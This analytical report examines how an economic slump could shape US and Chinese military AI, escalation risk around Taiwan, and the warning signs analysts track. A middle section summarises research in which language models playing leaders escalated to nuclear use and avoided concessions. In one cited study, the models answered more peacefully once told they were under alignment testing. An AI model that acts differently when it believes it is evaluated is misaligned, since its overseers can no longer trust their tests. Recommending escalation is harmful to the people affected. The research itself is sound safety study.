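China raised its 2020 defence budget by 6.6% during its worst slump in decades, while planning to cut non-essential spending by central ministries by more than half. The exception is 2010, when the increase halved after the global financial crisis, but it was back above 12% a year later. In recent years, the gap between the two columns is wider than it looks, because the economic growth figures are adjusted for price changes but the defence budget figures are not, and each yuan buys more when prices fall.

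The Pentagon thinks China's true military spending is well above the announced budget, and the Chinese government does not publish how much goes to AI. The available figures still suggest that a Chinese slump would slow military AI less than an American one, unless the Chinese slump was much deeper than the one in 2020.

### Failed suppliers and public opposition

A bust would bankrupt some companies that armed forces rely on. Start-ups that make drones or military software often depend on venture capital, and many have only one or two large customers. If a model developer failed, its military users would need someone else to maintain and update the model. The US government could step in, as it did in 2025 when it bought stakes in the chipmaker Intel and a rare earth producer. If the government were both an owner and the main customer of a company, it might be tempted to buy more than it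 needs.

Public opinion could also slow deployment. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, and Google did not renew the contract. In a slump, engineers who feared for their jobs would probably protest less, but voters might object more, since they could compare the cost of targeting software with cuts to services, and the war in Iran has made the software's mistakes familiar. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a September 2026 hearing in Washington on the difficulty of checking AI targeting. China has no equivalent public opposition.

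A slump would therefore probably speed up American deployment at first and slow it later, and would probably affect Chinese deployment less. Drones and software can arrive within months, so their deployment would speed up most at first, and armed forces would have less time to test them.

### A collision in the Taiwan Strait

Crisis stability is high when neither side feels pressure to strike first. AI could weaken it by adding machines to the crowded area around Taiwan and giving people less time to understand an accident. Chinese flights there have fallen, but coast guard patrols have increased (Zhang 2026, *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*). In July Taiwan recorded 244 sightings of Chinese government vessels, the most in any month (Lendon 2026, *Chinese government ships spotted in record numbers off Taiwan in July*).

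Suppose a Chinese drone is flying ahead of a coast guard patrol during a slump in 2028, near Penghu, a group of Taiwanese islands in the Taiwan Strait. It collides with a Taiwanese reconnaissance drone, and both fall into the sea. Neither operator saw the other aircraft in time, so neither knows it was an accident.

Within a minute, software in both command centres reports a lost drone and a hostile aircraft nearby, and labels the event a probable attack. Two Chinese ships turn towards the wreckage to recover it. The Taiwanese system was trained on exercises in which ships close in before a strike, so it raises its alert level. Taiwanese officers switch on coastal radars and send an unmanned boat to reach the wreckage first.

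Eight minutes after the collision, the Chinese system detects the radars and the boat. One of the captains knows that Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with boats like this one. The boat is 7 kilometres away and moving at 70 kilometres an hour, so he has six minutes to decide. While his superiors are still asking Beijing for instructions, he fires and destroys the boat.

The Taiwanese commander now sees shooting, and his screen lists the Chinese ships within range of his missiles. A missile from a ship 45 kilometres away, flying at 900 kilometres an hour, could destroy his radar in three minutes and leave him unable to aim. That gives him a reason to fire first, even though nobody has died and each side has only reacted to the other.

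An officer should distrust an AI system's warning of an attack even if the system is usually right. Suppose it detects 99% of real attacks and wrongly reports an attack in 1% of harmless incidents, and that one incident in 1,000 is a real attack. In 1,000 incidents it will give about one correct warning and ten false ones, so about 9% of its warnings will be correct. If firing first in a real attack would prevent 30 points of damage, and starting a needless war would cause 60, the officer should fire only if he thinks the chance of an attack is above 60/(30 + 60), or 67%. An officer who mistakes the system's 99% accuracy for the chance of an attack would fire.

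More drones would also mean more accidents. If each side doubled its drones in the same area from 100 to 200, the number of pairs of opposing drones that could collide would rise from 10,000 to 40,000. Avoidance software would prevent most collisions, but systems bought in a hurry might prevent fewer.

Real drone incidents have been less dangerous than this scenario. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed about 150 people in return for an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, and neither side used force afterwards. Losing a drone leaves no dead crew to avenge, but in both cases leaders also had hours or days to think.

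People also make mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error under pressure. Software might have identified the aircraft correctly. In 1983, however, a computer was wrong, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged its warning of American missiles to be false. His judgement mattered because his superiors had left the first decision about the warning to a person, who had a few minutes to doubt it.

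### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues also tested language models in the role of national leaders. In each simulation, copies of one of five models played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that every model escalated at first and that none de-escalated over a simulation. Companies have since replaced all five models, but a later study of 12 newer ones gave similar results, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

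In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

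The deadline results are the most relevant to the strait. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, because no scenario was run both with and without a deadline. The games also included random accidents, which replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had worsened an already extreme choice. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, in one game.

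Models that answer a single question are more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios with a fixed list of answers and collected about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of responses and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. The format may explain the difference from Payne's results, since a single question has no opponent who can escalate in return.

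The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer each time for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nuclear options made up 31% of responses for North Korea and 10% for the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which they cite, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

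Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war, varying five facts about the war. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. A military that tested a model in this way could therefore think it is more peaceful than it really is.

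In Chupilkin's results, strong public support for the war raised the models' willingness about half as much as a high chance of success did. Economic cost mattered least of the five facts, although it is one of the main deterrents to a war between the United States and China. An adviser with these priorities would be a poor check on a leader tempted to start a diversionary war for the rally in public support.

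None of these experiments measures how human commanders would behave. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four simulations, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the people in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to 33% of second-round ones. Both the people and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. But the people were American MBA students, who risked nothing by escalating, and nobody knows whether generals would have made the same choices.

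The experiments also let the models decide whether to use nuclear weapons, although seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said that people will keep control of those decisions. In the collision near Penghu, the danger came from people acting on a machine's description of events. To measure that danger, researchers would have to put experienced officers through the same simulated crisis with and without an AI system's warnings, and vary how long they had to decide.

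## Signs for analysts to watch

A warning sign is useful only if analysts can observe it early enough for someone to respond, and if it is much more common before an escalation than at other times. Angry speeches come before most wars, but governments also make them in most years of peace, so an analyst can learn little from one more speech.

### How far a sign should change an estimate

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious crisis between the United States and China is 2% a year, so that 20 in 1,000 such years would have a crisis. Suppose also that a certain sign appears before half of the crises and in a tenth of the quiet years. Analysts would see the sign 108 times, and a crisis would follow 10 times, so seeing it should raise their estimate from 2% to about 9%. Even though the sign is five times as likely before a crisis as in a quiet year, it would give about ten false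 alarms for each correct warning.

A sign that appears before 15% of crises and in 10% of quiet years is only 1.5 times as likely before a crisis as in a quiet year. If a crisis followed 20 of every 1,000 years, analysts would see the sign in 101 of those years, and a crisis would follow in three cases. Seeing the sign should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a crisis only from 2% to about 3%.

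A recession alone is one of these weaker signs. If recessions happen in one year out of seven and double the risk, an average annual risk of 2% means 1.75% in ordinary years and 3.5% in recession years. A doubling is close to the best case for the theory, since Zeigler and colleagues found one only for leaders who could run again and Boehmer found no rise. The evidence that recessions lead to hostile rhetoric is stronger.

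A slump also makes other signs harder to read, because governments take some of the same steps to survive a financial crisis as to prepare for a war. Suppose there is a 60% chance that China would tighten limits on moving money abroad before attacking Taiwan, and a 5% chance that it would do so in an ordinary year. If an analyst put the chance of an attack at 2%, seeing this step would raise the estimate to about 20%. But in a financial crisis, there might be a 40% chance that China would tighten the limits just to stop capital flight, as it did after the 2015 share crash. The same step would then raise the estimate only to about 3%.

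Analysts should not count signs that share a cause as separate evidence. If the estimated chance of a crisis starts at 2%, one sign that is five times as likely before a crisis as at other times would raise it to about 9%, and a second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to about 34%. If China sold US bonds only because it was already defending its currency, the bond sales would add nothing to the evidence from the currency defense, and the estimate should stay at 9%.

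### Published warning lists for Taiwan

John Culver spent 35 years at the CIA, much of it on East Asian security. Culver (2022), in *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan*, set out what China would have to do before an invasion and when:

- At least a year ahead, factories would greatly increase production of missiles and rockets.
- Six to twelve months ahead, the armed forces would probably stop discharging people whose service had ended.
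- Three to six months ahead, they would halt most regular training and service almost all their major equipment.
- At least three or four months ahead, the Party would order national mobilisation, which it has not done since 1979, and officials would take over ferries, trucks and aircraft.

The earliest of these signs is probably the weakest, because China has been expanding its missile production for years. The training sign is more useful, though analysts could easily mistake heavy training for a sign of imminent invasion. Connell notes that Chinese forces combined their last joint patrol of November 2026 with long-range flight training. By Culver's timetable, a force due to invade within a few months would have stopped such training to repair its aircraft. Continued training flights are therefore mildly reassuring about the next few months, but a long pause without a summit or a typhoon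 to explain it would be worrying.

Lyle Goldstein, who directs the Asia programme at the think tank Defense Priorities, expects much less warning than Culver does. He argues that China's ports are already full of suitable ships, so it could assemble an invasion fleet within days. The disagreement affects how much the absence of signs should reassure analysts. If Culver's signs would appear before 90% of invasions and in 5% of other years, their absence should lower a 2% estimate of the chance of invasion that year to about 0.2%. If they would appear before only 30% of invasions, the estimate should fall only to about 1.5%. Culver's argument is stronger for a full invasion, which needs fuel, hospitals and munitions as well as ships, but Goldstein's would fit the seizure of a small island such as Pratas.

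CSIS's *Economic Indicators of Chinese Military Action against Taiwan*, by Gerard DiPippo, separates slow changes from sudden ones. China has spent years stockpiling commodities, replacing foreign technology and reducing its use of the dollar, but it would do all this even if it only wanted to protect itself from sanctions. DiPippo thinks abrupt steps would reveal more, such as freezing foreign assets in China, selling US bonds quickly, rationing imported fuel, suspending key exports and stopping important people from travelling abroad. He warns that China's leaders might skip many of these steps to preserve surprise or avoid frightening markets.

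One of DiPippo's sudden signs has since appeared, but no attack followed. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 as a move in the trade war. Observers can also miss a real warning. After the 2014 sanctions, Russia built up its reserves and cut its dependence on foreign suppliers, and DiPippo notes that outsiders treated this as defensive until the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

False alarms are common in this field. According to *Clues to a conflict*, the Soviet KGB counted big blood-donation campaigns as possible preparation for a Western attack. Culver's list also includes public blood drives, though he expects them alongside field hospitals near the ports. In July 2023 the hedge fund manager Kyle Bass told a Washington audience that war over Taiwan was highly likely, and The Washington Times (2023) reported that he saw preparations for it in the coming months. An opinion article in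 The Washington Times (2025) treated China's hoarding of grain, fuel and metals as a similar sign. The war with Iran has since given every oil importer a peaceful reason to stockpile oil.

In *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, Moore lists 13 indicators of how Xi might reason about an invasion and finds that 11 favour action soon. Some of them, such as China's demographic pressures and the changing identity of Taiwan's people, move over decades. They may help explain why a war could happen, but they barely change between the year before a war and the year of the war itself.

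Another difficulty with purges is that they can support opposite conclusions. In *Where There Is No Will*, Hõbepappel (2026) thought an attack unlikely when only two men, both with other demanding jobs, remained on the commission that runs China's armed forces. But he also considered that Xi might have removed General Zhang Youxia because Zhang thought an early attack infeasible. If a purge is about as likely before a war as at other times, it should not change an analyst's estimate of the risk of war.

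All these lists are mainly about invasion, which is the least plausible response to a slump. A quarantine would need far less preparation because China's coast guard already patrols the area. Connell counts 72 coast guard incursions in the first 11 months of 2026, or six to seven a month, so another patrol near Kinmen would be routine. The first boarding of a merchant ship bound for Taiwan would be a warning.

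Vigil Consilium's *Taiwan Strait weekly brief* (2026) checks for boardings, inspections and closure areas, and it found none in the last full week of November. It also sets normal ranges in advance, such as five to nine naval vessels a day near Taiwan. The November average of about 7.7 was the highest of 2026 but still within that range. Every year has a highest month, so an analyst who has not set a range beforehand will always find a record to report.

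### The revised mobilisation law

The Chinese legislature revised the National Defence Mobilisation Law on 28 August 2026, the first update since 2010. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) gives its purpose as "a rapid transition between peacetime and wartime". An official quoted in Taipei Times' *China revises mobilization law for ‘national unification’* (2026) linked the revision to Xi's ambitions for Taiwan. Global Times' *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026) countered such criticism, arguing that stronger Chinese defences make the region more peaceful.

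The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, gave the most detailed warning. In its *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, Ha (2026) judged that the law would help China to use civilian ships in an invasion and to mobilise its AI and drone companies. Ha thinks the government might invoke the law short of war, because it covers a "direct threat" to China's development interests as well as its territory. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* adds that the government can now expropriate private property, a broader power than the old one to requisition it. It also reports that some experts think this power extends to foreign companies.

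Other analysts see less of a break with the past. *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), from the Polish think tank OSW, says the law does not revolutionise the system, though it gives the Party and Xi more direct control. Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* examines the April draft, which extended stockpiling duties to data and software, and concludes that its technology clauses mostly codified changes already under way.

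A new Chinese law on military matters is weak evidence of a coming war. In *How to read Xi Jinping*, which answered an earlier alarm of this kind, Culver counted at least eight such laws since 1997, roughly one every three years, and none of them led to a war.

An order that put the law into effect would be much stronger evidence. But if Ha is right that the government could use the law short of war, the first order might accompany a quarantine rather than an invasion. Analysts would also have to rule out a drill. Culver describes a leaked recording of a 2022 mobilisation exercise in Guangdong province that involved almost 1,000 ships and 20 airports, and he thinks such exercises probably happen every year.

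Military orders to civilian drone makers would be another useful sign. Domino Theory reports an estimate by researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology that China's drone industry could meet only 60% of wartime needs, even though it has about 70% of the world's production capacity. A government that expected a war soon would try to increase drone production first.

### The signs along the chain

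The table traces the steps from an economic slump to conflict. Rung numbers refer to the escalation ladder, where 1 is hostile rhetoric, 2 is trade controls, 3 is grey-zone pressure, 4 is a quarantine or blockade, and 5 is armed attack.

| Link | Sign | Data | Known false alarm | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the slump | US unemployment half a point above its low of the past year; falling Chinese output | US Labor Department, monthly; China's statistics bureau, quarterly | US unemployment passed this mark in mid-2024, but no recession followed | 1–2 |
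| Threat to the leader's hold on office | Falling approval of a president who can run again; sudden removals at the top of the Party | Opinion polls, at least monthly; Xinhua, irregularly | Rumours of a coup in Beijing in September 2022 | 1–3 |
| Official rhetoric | Threats that name a specific step; appeals to accept wartime hardship | *People's Daily*, daily | A stern warning about rare earths in May 2019 | 1–5 |
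| Preparation for sanctions | Rapid sales of US bonds; emergency purchases of grain or fuel | US Treasury and Chinese customs, monthly | Bass's warning in 2023 | 4–5 |
| Military logistics and civilian mobilisation | A stop on discharges; a halt to training; a mobilisation order | Satellite images and ship tracking, daily; Chinese provincial media | A stop on discharges in 2007, before elections in Taiwan | 4–5 |
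| Chip policy | New American licence rules; wider Chinese controls on rare earths | US Federal Register, every working day; Chinese commerce ministry, irregularly | Trump's threat of an extra 100% tariff in October 2025 | 2 |
| Rules for military AI | Looser limits on autonomous weapons; retreat from human control of nuclear weapons | Pentagon directives and Chinese white papers, often years apart | AI clauses in the 2026 mobilisation law | 3–5 |

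The order in which these signs appear can show whether a slump is the cause. If a leader were escalating to divert attention from the economy, a deep slump and a threat to the leader should come before the harsh words and the new controls. The American chip rule of November 2026 came without a slump, so it fits a different explanation.

Some data arrive too late to give much warning. The US Treasury publishes data on foreign holdings of its bonds about six weeks after the month they cover, so a quick sale would be over before it showed up. Rules for military AI change so rarely that an analyst would learn more from budgets and contracts.

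There is too much official rhetoric for analysts to read, so researchers at George Mason University's Mercatus Center use language models to search Chinese Communist Party propaganda for early signs of a crisis over Taiwan. Their work builds on an earlier project, co-created by Weifeng Zhong, that uses *People's Daily* to predict Chinese policy. China has never invaded Taiwan, so researchers can test such a method on past crises but not on an invasion, the event that worries people most.

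Even experienced readers can misjudge a phrase. In a 2019 commentary on rare earths, the People's Daily told the United States "don't say we didn't warn you", words that commentators associate with China's wars against India and Vietnam. China did not impose new restrictions on rare earth exports until 2025.

### Signs of calming

Because meetings between Trump and Xi have become routine, a cancellation would be more informative than another meeting. Suppose planned summits go ahead in 95% of quiet years and in half of the years that lead to a crisis. If the estimated chance of a crisis were 2% beforehand, a summit that went ahead would lower it to about 1%, and a cancellation would raise it to about 17%.

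The length of a truce matters, as well as whether it is renewed. The trade truce first ran for a year but was extended for only two months. A long renewal in January 2027 would be a better sign than another short one. Rising rare earth shipments in Chinese customs data would be better still, because they would show that China was carrying out the deal.

Military contacts are most informative when something has gone wrong. The American and Chinese defence chiefs held a video call on 9 September 2025 (Morris and Gao 2025, *PLA Watch*), but a scheduled call in a calm month is little evidence of how the two militaries would communicate in a crisis. In February 2023 China declined a call from the US defence secretary just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. If a Chinese officer answered the telephone within an hour of a collision in the Taiwan Strait, that would be strong evidence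 that both governments wanted to contain the incident.

A drop in the number of Chinese ships or aircraft near Taiwan can mislead analysts, because China can replace one kind of pressure with another. Taiwan's count of Chinese government vessels fell from 165 in October to 79 in November, but the average number of Chinese naval ships rose that month to its highest of the year.

### Forecasts, markets and surveys

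Forecasting sites combine many people's reading of these signs into one number. On Metaculus, where the public makes forecasts, *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) gave a 20% chance of an invasion before 2028 at one point in 2025. By that November, the forecast had fallen to 10%, or about 5% a year. US officials also think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely, partly because China hopes for a friendlier winner in Taiwan's 2028 election, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026).

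Forecasts over longer periods and for lesser steps are higher.

| Event | Forecast | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Full invasion before 2028 | 10% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Full invasion before 2030 | 32% | Manifold, 2026 |
| Full blockade before 2030 | 40% | Metaculus, November 2025 |
| Taiwan accuses China of landing troops on Pratas before 2027 | 23% | Good Judgment Open, early 2026 |

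The second figure comes from Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, a market where people bet play money, and the last comes from Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic* (2026). The blockade figure deserves less weight than the invasion figures from Metaculus because only 90 people contributed to it, compared with 886 for the invasion question.

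The track record is too short to show whether such forecasts are good. Improve the News quotes a Metaculus forecast of a 10% chance that China would attack or blockade Taiwan during 2026. China had done neither by early December, but a 10% forecast already implies a 90% chance that neither would happen all year. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk at 2% and another at 5%. The chance of 20 peaceful years would be 67% if the first were right and 36% if the second were, so even two decades of peace would less than double the odds that the first forecaster was right rather than the second.

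Questions about lower levels of escalation, such as whether a truce will lapse or a coast guard will board ships, would test forecasters sooner because they can be settled within months. Forecasters who did well on many of these would deserve more trust on questions about rarer events.

Betting markets can also overstate the risk of unlikely events. If savings earn 4% interest, a trader who is certain that no invasion will happen within a year will pay only about 96 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if there is none. Unless the market pays interest on the stake, the price then implies a 4% risk even if nobody expects an invasion. The distortion is smaller for questions that will be settled soon. *Trump-Xi Meeting Prediction Market Odds At 2%* (Francis, 2026) reported a price near 2% on the betting site Polymarket for a "Taiwan endorsement" around the September summit, only days before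 the leaders met.

Prediction markets also need someone to decide whether an event has happened. According to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*, Polymarket's invasion question can rely on confirmation from China, Taiwan, the United Nations or any permanent member of the Security Council, or on a consensus of credible reporting. These sources would probably agree about a landing but might disagree for weeks about whether customs inspections amounted to a blockade.

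Expert surveys also have problems. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts over two decades and found that the experts often did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change. CISS surveyed dozens of Chinese experts about 2026. They ranked the separation of American and Chinese technology third among China's risks and expected it to peak around the US midterm elections. November's chip rule fits that prediction. They also listed a partial bursting of the AI bubble as unlikely but damaging. CISS published ranks instead of probabilities, so nobody can score the forecasts precisely.

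Analysts who want to know whether a recession makes an invasion more likely could ask forecasters for the chance of an invasion with and without a recession. The answers could mislead them, because an invasion would itself cause a recession. Suppose that recessions have no effect on the chance of war, that the yearly chance of an invasion is 2%, and that 15% of peaceful years have a recession anyway. Good forecasters would still put the chance of an invasion at 12% in a recession year and at zero in any other year. To avoid this, the question should be about an invasion in the year after a recession begins.
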